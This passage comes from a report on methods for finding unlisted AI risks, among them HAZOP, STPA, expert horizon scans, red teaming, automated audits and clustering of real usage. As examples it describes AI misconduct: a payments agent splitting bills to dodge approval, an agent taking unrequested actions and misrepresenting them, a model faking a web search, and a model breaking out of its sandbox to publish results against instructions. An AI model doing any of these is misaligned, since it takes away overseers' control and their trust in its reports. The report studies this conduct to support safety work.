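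1. Divide the system into elements and state the design intent of each, meaning how it should work.
2. Choose the parameters that matter for that element, such as flow, amount or timing.
3. Combine each parameter with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination that makes sense describes a deviation from the design intent.
4. Ask what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it, and record the answers on a worksheet.

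In a chemical plant, "no" and "flow" might lead the team to a blocked cooling pipe and then to an overheating reactor. Going through every guideword makes people discuss deviations they would otherwise think too dull or unlikely to mention. But they usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss a harm that requires several at once. They can also miss harm done by a system that works as intended, because there is no deviation to find.

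SWIFT, the "structured what-if technique", is looser. The facilitator combines the question "what if?" with prompts about things like timing and amount. Koessler and Schuett note that it takes relatively little time in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. A participant might ask, "What if every company in the industry buys the same software?" Applying guidewords to a single component wouldn't produce that question. However, SWIFT doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask it, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

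### HAZOP applied to an email and payments agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its inbox and bank account. The agent checks invoices against orders, answers suppliers and pays bills of up to €10,000 by itself. It asks the finance manager to approve anything larger. The design intent is to pay the right supplier the right amount on the due date, and to tell each supplier only what that supplier needs to know.

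The last column of the worksheet below compares each result with the domains that codes and company frameworks usually name: CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control or automated AI research.

| Guideword and parameter | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm | Usual named domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, payment | The agent stops paying a supplier | It mistakes a genuine change of bank details for fraud | The supplier cannot pay its staff | Outside |
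| More, amount | It pays an invoice twice | A reminder looks like a new invoice | The company loses money | Outside |
| Less, amount | It deducts invented charges | It has learnt that small suppliers rarely object | Small firms lose money they are owed | Outside |
| Part of, amount | It splits a €15,000 bill into two payments | It has learnt that approval causes delays | The manager no longer controls large payments | Close to loss of control |
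| Other than, payee | It pays a criminal | A forged email contains hidden instructions | Theft | Close to cyberattacks |
| As well as, information | It explains a delay by mentioning an employee's illness | It has read another email thread | Private health information leaks | Outside |
| Late, timing | It pays every bill weeks late | It is trying to keep the company's bank balance high | Suppliers run short of cash | Outside |

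Five of the seven results fall outside the usual domains, but that doesn't make them serious unlisted risks. The company can correct a duplicate payment. The late payments are more worrying if thousands of companies use the same agent, because many small suppliers could then run out of cash at the same time. The team has to look beyond the single company on its worksheet to see this. It has found a candidate risk using HAZOP, but someone still has to work out how large the harm could become.

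### Working back from a harm with a fishbone diagram

A fishbone diagram works backwards from a harm to its causes. The team writes the harm at the "head" of the fish and draws a "bone" for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods, management or the environment. The team then keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, and one reason for the mismatch is that an old tyre was replaced with a newer version.

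For the payments agent, the head might be "a supplier goes bankrupt while waiting for our payment". Under management, the team could find that the company rewards the finance department for holding cash. Under people, it might find that nobody reads suppliers' complaints because the agent answers them. Testing the model would not reveal either cause, because neither is a fault in the model.

The method is quick and helps a team find new routes to a harm it already has in mind. It is much less useful for finding a new kind of harm, because someone has to name the harm at the head of the diagram first. Koessler and Schuett add that the team will miss the causes in any category it leaves out, and that the diagram cannot represent feedback loops, such as competition between companies. Campos and colleagues suggest a modest role that suits the method well, using it early in the review of red-teaming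 results, when a tester has found something odd and the developer needs to know what might have caused it.

### STPA and the ways a control can become unsafe

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), her theory is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

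An analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them. The STPA handbook calls these states "hazards", a narrower use of the word than ISO's. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the example, the manager controls the agent by approving payments, and the agent controls the bank account. The manager learns what is happening mainly from the agent's summaries.

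For every instruction in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets these out, and they apply to the manager's approval as follows:

- **Not given.** The manager is on holiday, so an urgent payment never leaves.
- **Given when it causes harm.** The manager approves a payment to a fraudster, because the agent's summary leaves out that the bank details changed yesterday.
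- **Given at the wrong time.** The approval arrives after the company has cancelled the order.
- **Given for the wrong duration.** A standing approval remains in force after the contract has ended.

The last stage is to work out why each of these might happen. In the fraud case, the manager handles 80 requests a day and sees only the summary. The same model chooses the payment and writes the summary, so the summary may repeat a mistake the model made in choosing the payment. The model, the manager and the approval screen are all working normally, yet the check is nearly useless. A safer design would show the manager the original invoice and any recent change of bank details, taken directly from the company's records.

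HAZOP also led to the forged email, but it drew attention to the payment. With STPA, the team examines the safeguard and finds that the company's main protection depends on information from the agent it is supposed to control. STPA's weakness is that it depends on the team's initial list of what is worth protecting. If nobody lists the suppliers' solvency, the analyst has no reason to treat late payment as unsafe.

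### An early assessment of these methods

Koessler and Schuett published their review in July 2023, when few companies had deployed AI agents. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten that companies could use to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They recommended fishbone diagrams and more cautiously "encouraged" the use of STPA, which takes longer to learn and apply. They classed STPA as a technique for analysing risks, although parts of it clearly help to identify them. They reported the claim by STPA's inventors that it finds more causes of accidents than other methods, but noted that it may only find different ones.

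They left out HAZOP because it is a traditional technique for hardware reliability and may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes. They left out SWIFT because it resembles the fishbone method, which gives participants more freedom. They based these judgements on the literature rather than on trials with AI systems.

The case against HAZOP has weakened since then. Koessler and Schuett themselves advised reconsidering hardware techniques if AI became part of critical infrastructure or if companies used one AI system to keep another in check. An agent with a fixed set of tools also resembles industrial equipment much more than a chatbot does. An analyst can specify what a payment should do, and therefore what would count as a deviation. Koessler and Schuett's doubt about complex interactions still applies, as the late payments showed.

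### Crossing capabilities, knowledge and affordances

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) developed aspect-oriented hazard analysis for general-purpose models in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The method describes a model by its capabilities, its domain knowledge and its affordances, meaning the inputs, configurations and surroundings that allow it to act, such as internet access. A fourth category covers the parts of society where harm could occur. Assessors examine these aspects in three ways.

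In bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others constant, and consider what new harms become possible. In competence-incompetence analysis, they separate harm that a model does by succeeding at something from harm it does by failing, and look for mixtures of the two. Finally, they combine aspects in pairs to find dangers that neither creates alone.

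The payments agent shows why the pairs matter. It can tell from the inbox which suppliers are close to bankruptcy, and it controls when they are paid. If the company has told it to get the best terms, it could delay paying the most desperate suppliers until they accept a large discount. A HAZOP team might not see any deviation, because the agent is doing its job very well. The harm also doesn't fit the Code's definition of manipulation, because the agent is pressuring only a few small businesses.

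Assessors then turn such a candidate into a risk pathway, a chain of steps from an aspect of the model to a harm in society. They can build it forwards from the model or backwards from the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues also supply a list of "propagation operators", mechanisms by which a harm spreads or grows. These include "accrual", in which small harms add up, and "correlation", in which many organisations come to rely on similar models. An assessor who applies correlation to the discounts would ask what happens when most large buyers use such an agent, a question that a HAZOP team would have had to think of unprompted.

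The method gives up depth for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for unlisted risks, because a rough description is enough to start a proper analysis. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so for three or more aspects they advise using known threats and ideas from the team instead of checking every combination.

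Evidence that the method works is thin so far. Experts who reviewed it praised the pathways and the attention to competent but harmful behaviour, but their praise doesn't show how many new hazards a team would find with it. The accompanying workbook was an early version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples it provides, which is also a danger with starting lists.

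### What applications to AI have found

Mylius applied STPA to a research agent inside an AI company and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that a less structured analysis could overlook. Mylius compared the results with an outline of a safety argument, which was easy to improve on because its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. Mylius also took the dangerous states from an existing threat model and considered only losses to the company. The exercise therefore supports using STPA to find new routes to a known danger, but provides little evidence about whether it can find a new domain of harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also starts from a danger already on the Code's list.

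Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, made a useful change to the first step. They analysed an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the other people invited. Before listing losses, they identified everyone affected, including the invitees, and considered what each would value. They then defined a loss for each value, such as a leak of private information for privacy. In one of their scenarios, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and tells colleagues what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and the harm falls outside the usual named domains.

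Doshi and colleagues wrote rules against such leaks and checked them in a formal model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found ways for private data to escape, but with them it found none among the sequences of actions it examined. This gives stronger assurance than most tests, but only for hazards the team had turned into rules.

Language models may be able to do some of this work, because each step is small and well defined. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at exploring problems using a six-item checklist of ways a control can become unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steered the results, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A developer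 that relied on such a tool could get a list of hazards that looked thorough but had been secretly influenced by someone.

The analysis need not take prohibitive effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google, on the reliability of its online services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. An analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew the purpose of the system they were studying.

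### Can the methods work without a design intent?

The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no such purpose, so its developer cannot say what counts as a deviation. Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose systems strain methods built for bounded, predictable systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to a similar assumption in classical risk assessment, that people can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail. Doshi and colleagues accept the difficulty and limit their work to single-task agents.

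This objection applies most strongly to HAZOP. A developer can use it on its own products and on common configurations, such as a model with a web browser or access to payments, and repeat it when adding a tool, but this would cover only part of what customers do. The design intent can also be the problem. If the company in the example wanted to pay its suppliers late, the worksheet would not include the seventh row, because late payment would no longer be a deviation from the intent.

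STPA depends less on a statement of purpose because it starts from losses. The developer's safeguards also have a clear purpose, even if the model does not. The developer can examine who may restrict access, what monitoring staff see and how quickly they can withdraw a feature. To avoid listing only its own losses, the developer could take them from the Code's five broad types of risk, beginning with public health. Asking how long an action continues might then reveal emotional reliance, if a chatbot keeps encouraging a lonely user to talk for hours every day.

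System boundaries are harder to deal with. According to Koessler and Schuett, the system in an STPA may include only parts that the organisation has some control over. The medicine shortage would arise from interactions between several companies' purchasing agents, so no company's diagram would include it. The aspect-oriented method has no such restriction, so assessors can follow a harm into the wider economy. But the further they go from the model, the more they have to guess how other people and organisations will behave.

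Even analyzing the manager's approval requires knowledge from two companies. The business knows how carefully its staff read invoices, and the developer knows more about how the model behaves when its instructions reward speed or savings.

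## Expert elicitation and horizon scanning

Some hazards appear in no catalogue or system diagram because the people who noticed them never wrote them down. A helpline volunteer may have taken calls from people upset that a chatbot's personality had changed overnight. A hospital buyer may know how quickly a medicine runs out when two large customers order at once. Expert elicitation means questioning such people in a structured way. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for important threats and opportunities that a field does not yet recognise well. Conservation scientists began a yearly global scan in 2009, and researchers in bioengineering and biosecurity have since run similar ones.

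### From private answers to a shared list

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a more recent version that adds a discussion. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Organisers recruit a diverse group, and each expert studies the question alone and gives a private first estimate. Everyone then sees the collected estimates and discusses them with a facilitator. Finally, each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, which need not agree with the others, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically.

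Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used IDEA to find and rank emerging issues:

1. The 38 participants each submitted two to five issues that they considered novel, plausible and high-impact. Merging duplicates left 83.
2. Each participant privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers kept the 41 issues with the highest average scores.
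4. The group discussed these at a workshop, with some people acting as devil's advocates.
5. Participants scored the issues again, which produced a final list of 20.

Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score. They subtracted the participant's average from the score and divided the result by the participant's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. For example, a generous scorer with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 100 might give an issue 800, while a harsh scorer with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50 might give it 250. Both z-scores are 1 because each score is one standard deviation above that person's average.

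Participants in a horizon scan can look well beyond their own memories for issues to consider. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts each gathered up to five issues by asking colleagues and searching social media, news, podcasts, reports and recent papers. The 2014 conservation scan had 20 core participants, but at least 369 people contributed.

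The candidates also need to be about equally specific. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the 2017 predecessor of Kemp and colleagues' scan, warns that broad issues usually score higher because they contain many narrower ones. "Harm to mental health" would probably score higher than "users deteriorate after a company withdraws a chatbot's voice", although the second description would be much more useful to a developer.

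### Why people should answer alone first

In an ordinary meeting, people have to wait for others to finish speaking, and some keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) gives these problems as reasons to use structured methods instead of free-form brainstorming. The first suggestion can also steer everyone towards similar ideas, especially if it concerns a danger recently in the news.

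The developer also learns more from private answers. If six people separately mention emotional reliance on chatbots, the developer has six observations to compare, but it may have only one if a single person mentions it in a meeting and the other five nod.

Discussion afterwards is still valuable because it can expose a shared assumption. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to study military AI that enhances human performance. Participants initially assumed that AI would only advise and that a human would always make the decision. During the discussion, some relaxed or changed that view for uses such as logistics. A questionnaire built on the original assumption would not have prompted them to do so.

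### Finding a risk and estimating a known one

An expert panel can suggest risks that nobody has listed, or it can estimate how likely a known risk is. A duty to search for unlisted risks mainly concerns suggesting new ones, but most of the evidence for these methods concerns estimating likelihood.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 participants, in eight groups, made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers can compare such estimates with what later happens, but the participants don't have to think of the events themselves. Kemp and colleagues also cite early forecasting studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

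*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method that could help a developer analyse a risk it had already identified, in this case cyberattack. In the pilot study, experts used results from Cybench, an AI benchmark, to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario.

A panel could accurately estimate the harm from withdrawing a chatbot's voice even if its members would never have thought of that harm unprompted. Still, good forecasters may also be good at thinking of new risks, since both tasks require knowledge and imagination.

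### How earlier scans turned out

The best available check on a search for new issues comes from conservation. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced each of the 15 topics in the 2009 scan through the scientific literature and news media. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects, and six had moderate effects. One had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

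That is an impressive record for topics chosen because they were poorly known. However, the people who ran the scans also judged the results, and news coverage may reflect public attention more than actual harm. There was no comparison group, such as scientists who spent the same time reading journals. Most importantly for a safety search, the count leaves out important issues that the 2009 panel missed.

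Participants in a scan can also identify a danger but miss its consequences. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that, before the Covid-19 pandemic, the country's 2020 scan had identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, but its participants had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation. An AI developer could make the same mistake by listing "emotional reliance" as a risk without considering how an outage of its system would affect crisis helplines.

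Results also depend heavily on who takes part and how the organisers define the subject. The 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans each listed 20 issues, but the lists differed substantially. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to a broader definition of bioengineering, changes in research and the wider world, and new participants, who made up half of the 2020 group. A developer that runs one panel can therefore expect a second panel to find different risks.

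### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent AI exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of MIT's risk taxonomy. On average, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments added no AI-specific safeguards. Because the experts rated a list fixed in advance, the results indicate which known risks deserve attention but not whether the list is complete.

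The study does, however, suggest two weaknesses in rating forms. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the subdomain that includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns but twentieth in the severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people, or that some dangers came to mind more easily for people outside the relevant field. The form also had no suitable place for harm to AI systems themselves, and experts struggled to rate such harm. A developer whose panel must use a form designed around familiar harms could miss an unfamiliar one in the same way.

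Hereth and colleagues asked their 33 participants to propose issues, which is closer to an open search. The group submitted 62 distinct issues and reduced them to 12. One of the more unusual was "disenhancement", in which a soldier might gain a new sense from an AI-powered brain implant, such as detecting electric fields, and then have to give it up on leaving the army. The loss could resemble a disability and damage the person's sense of self. This candidate risk is specific enough for a team to analyse, and it falls outside the Code's four specified risks. Some of the other issues were already familiar, such as the use of AI by employers and armed forces to select recruits, which participants noted was already happening.

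Writing scenarios can also help identify candidate risks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios in which groups of AI agents cause harm in electricity grids and social welfare, and describes such risks as largely overlooked in earlier literature. A developer could apply the same approach to the purchasing agents that exhaust the supply of a medicine, by writing out what each agent sees, what it does next and how the others respond.

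Government scenarios tend to be broader. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with outcomes ranging from gradual effects of AI adoption to global catastrophe. Such scenarios can help a developer think through consequences, but they are less likely to reveal a fault in a particular product.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with an advisory panel that included nominees from more than 30 countries. They assessed existing evidence about emerging risks rather than searching for unlisted ones. A developer should read the report, but that would not replace asking people what the literature leaves out.

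### Who should be on the panel

Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. But members needed at least two years in a relevant professional role or at least three substantial research contributions, so most people in these groups would not have qualified. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Some members had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

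Other scans have had similar gaps. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that industry, communities and policymakers were under-represented in theirs. The South African scan recommends including farmers' representatives and indigenous and local knowledge holders in future. In the military AI scan, about 73% of participants were men, partly because women and non-binary people accepted invitations less often. Gaps can therefore remain even when a varied group is invited, if some of its members cannot spare the time or afford to travel.

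Developers that consult experts and lay people under Measure 3.1 of the Code still have to decide whom to ask. A sensible panel on emotional reliance would include psychiatrists, helpline staff, heavy and former chatbot users, and users' families. A panel on the medicine shortage would include pharmacists and hospital buyers. Lay participants know things about daily life that engineers don't, but the developer has to show them what an unreleased model can do.

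A developer can also hear from people it would not think to invite to a panel. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends giving the public accessible ways to report harms they have observed or perceived. Public reporting works best after release, when people have something to report, whereas a panel can consider a model before release.

### Blind spots, false alarms and old answers

Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may overlook the same danger. Anonymous scoring doesn't solve this, and it can make matters worse if the organisers mistake agreement for proof. Kemp and colleagues report the criticism that the Delphi method can create unjustified confidence in essentially subjective judgements. Recruiting people with different experience should help more than adding another round of scoring.

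Averaging can also remove the knowledge that a varied panel is meant to provide. If a psychiatrist on a panel of 20 gives a candidate risk a z-score of 2.5, and the other 19 members, who know little about the subject, each give it −0.3, the average is −0.16. The risk could then easily miss a shortlist of the top half. A developer could prevent this by letting each member save one candidate from elimination and by keeping the full list for later reviews.

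A panel may also lead the developer to investigate dangers that never materialise. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) explains that weak signals, meaning ambiguous early hints of a change, can only be confirmed once the change has or has not happened. A sudden rise in online searches about conjunctivitis, for example, might reflect an outbreak or just a television programme. For severe risks, it is worth spending a few days on a false alarm to catch a real danger. But a developer could miss a serious warning among hundreds of vague ones, so the scoring rounds are still necessary.

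Horizon scanning has to be faster in AI than in conservation. Hereth and colleagues held their workshop in June 2022 and published the results in December 2025. Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat their scan every three years, and the South African scan proposes a review about every five years. Those intervals are far too long for a company that releases several models a year. A small standing panel that met before each major release would suit a developer better, even if its meetings were less thorough than a full scan.

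### Using language models to suggest hazards

Language models can suggest hazards in minutes and produce more on request. The evidence so far suggests that they help people produce longer lists, but not that they find risks nobody has described.

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 people assessed either a companion chatbot or a medical system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Some teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas and real incidents. For the chatbot, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and those without it listed 80. Expert raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe, but not significantly more novel. For the medical system, the difference was small, at 46 risks against 42. The researchers noticed that participants' own ideas dealt more with society and long-term effects, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the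 model could do.

The tool used GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models, so newer ones might do better. How people used the tool may matter more than which model it ran on. Many participants wanted to finish their own ideas before consulting it, which is consistent with the argument for having people answer privately first. One participant observed that the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

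Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had a language model play people with a stake in a companion chatbot, starting with roles such as developer, user and regulator. Each simulated person suggested others to include, then proposed risks after seeing the ones proposed by connected roles. The researchers prioritized risks from roles that linked otherwise separate groups, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist. Expert raters scored these risks about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, on a five-point scale.

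This result is weaker evidence for finding unlisted risks than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues compared the output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had already named and scored only the matches, so the test left out any risk that the simulation found and the practitioners had missed. More than half of the practitioners' risks had no match in the AI output. Raters can also judge a risk original when it is already in a well-known catalogue. One of the risks with the highest novelty score was unhealthy over-reliance on a chatbot, which, as Zhou and colleagues note, earlier literature had already described.

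Their second experiment is more encouraging. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams started from the practitioners' list of risks and six from the simulated list, and all then repeatedly asked what would happen next. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks per team, but the teams with the simulated list found more indirect ones, averaging 21.1 risks in total against 15.6.

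Simulated people may therefore be useful for starting a discussion among real people. But the experiment counted risks without checking how serious or new they were, and no team worked without a starting list. It also didn't compare users with experts, so it cannot show whether affected people find risks that experts miss. Zhou and colleagues warn developers not to give auditors or regulators the simulation's output as a substitute for evidence from real people.

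## Open-ended testing and monitoring after release

Expert panels and hazard analyses depend on people imagining what a model might do. Developers can also observe what it does by probing it before release and studying how people use it afterwards.

### How open-ended red teaming works

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Campos and colleagues want developers to use their own staff and outside teams for open-ended red teaming, and to promise not to suppress what the outside teams find. Testers should have relevant expertise, a method for exploring the model systematically, and enough time, resources and access.

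The developer then examines the findings in stages. Suppose a tester playing a lonely user says goodnight, and a companion chatbot replies that it will be miserable until the user returns. A colleague might first check whether the chatbot does this regularly. If it does, a psychologist could judge whether such replies might harm anyone. The developer does full risk modelling only for findings that still look serious, writing out each step from the behaviour to the harm. In this case, users might feel guilty about leaving, talk for longer each night and gradually stop seeing friends. Working in stages keeps a wide search practical because specialists don't have to analyse every odd reply.

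Campos and colleagues expect developers to do most of their risk modelling before training finishes, but open-ended red teaming needs a model to test. It therefore happens late, when a serious discovery is most likely to delay a release. Measure 3.2 of the EU Code also requires open-ended testing, but it is unclear whether this testing must look for risks the developer has not yet identified.

### What crowdworkers tried in 2022

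*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to do open-ended testing on a large scale. The researchers paid 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The instructions suggested a few topics but did not define "harmful". At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one.

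Besides the expected insults and discrimination, this freedom produced small groups of attacks that sought subtle misinformation or concerned animal abuse. Reviewers who sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks using 20 topic labels often had to choose "Other".

The workers made almost 39,000 attempts with open instructions but still left large gaps, including two fairly simple kinds of attack. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, even though the models had learnt some programming. The published data also had no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's own staff found that this would make it produce offensive material. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Because Anthropic paid for each set of conversations, some workers saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for an insulting word that began with a particular letter and referred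 to a particular group.

### Automated audits

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of something to investigate, such as how an AI agent reacts when it finds evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company. A model acting as the auditor then writes the instructions for the model being tested and the user's messages, makes up tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts.

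Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Some models tried to report their fictional employers' wrongdoing without permission. Anthropic had already seen this in tests of Claude 4, but when it varied the details, it found that models sometimes reported companies even for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

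Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. Running each seed with two auditor models produced 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judge models scored every transcript. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for repeatedly taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the auditor asked. Separate tests of initiative and honesty might have missed the connection between these behaviors.

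Petri is only partly an open-ended search, because somebody has to think of each seed and decide what the judge should score. Anthropic tries to widen the range by drawing on real incidents and considering situations that are not yet plausible. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses models with hidden behaviours, adds a score for "unprompted bizarre behaviour". Its judge rates about 318 Petri transcripts per model for this and for concerning behaviour, and an AI investigator can read the 50 with the highest combined scores. The added score is helpful because it can draw attention to something that nobody has named as a harm.

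Other audits are more realistic but search more narrowly. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor takes over partway through an existing transcript of a coding agent at work, which puts the target model in a more natural situation. However, each seed has its own judge, which checks only for the behaviour that the seed describes.

Auditor and judge models also have weaknesses. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. Judges sometimes refuse to rate an audit. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers asked two models to rate how auditors had behaved in 893 audits. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about CBRN and cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. A developer that relied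 on a single judge could have no ratings for some of the most dangerous material.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has tried a testing method that does not require anyone to invent a scenario. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, started with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. They cut off each conversation after a user message and had another model write the next reply. To check an unreleased model this way, a developer runs an automated audit of the replies to find new kinds of misbehaviour, then uses AI graders to count the known kinds.

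Williams and colleagues tested the method on "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. They found that their audit would have revealed this before release. OpenAI now tracks calculator hacking as one of 20 categories of misbehaviour.

This is encouraging but limited evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. A catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A developer that discovers a behaviour may also fail to predict how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The main reason seems to be that the simulation differed too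 much from the real product.

Emotional reliance is another of the 20 categories, although the frameworks in METR's survey leave it out. A risk can therefore be missing from a company's safety framework while staff elsewhere in the company measure it. Graders flagged 12.6 replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance in GPT-5.2 and 32.1 in GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted that the rate would fall to 10.6.

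Outside researchers could use a weaker version of the method to look for new behaviours in ordinary chats without access to a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from this data were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. However, WildChat contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

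### Finding patterns in how people use a model

After release, a developer has far more evidence but cannot ask staff to read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Staff can then browse the groups from broad topics to narrower ones. In ordinary use, they see only groups that contain enough separate accounts and conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

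Clustering starts from what people actually do, so it can find uses that the writers of a list of test prompts did not expect. It can also reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. For example, Anthropic noticed a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke its rules by itself, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, so Anthropic removed them. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it used Clio to look for harms that its testers had not anticipated.

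The published examples provide only modest evidence that clustering finds unlisted risks. Anthropic's policies already prohibited coordinated abuse. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed before the 2024 US elections involved ordinary campaigning tasks, which its rules also banned. Clio's clearest success was finding blind spots in existing safeguards, which are new ways around known rules rather than new domains of harm. For example, automatic filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

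Privacy protections also limit the search, because groups too small to display may contain the unusual cases a safety team most wants to see. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off some of the protections and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Privacy is not guaranteed even with the protections on, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's summaries.

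### What happens after a discovery

A discovery is more useful if the developer tests later models for the same behaviour, as OpenAI did after problems with a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, staff had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published the results.

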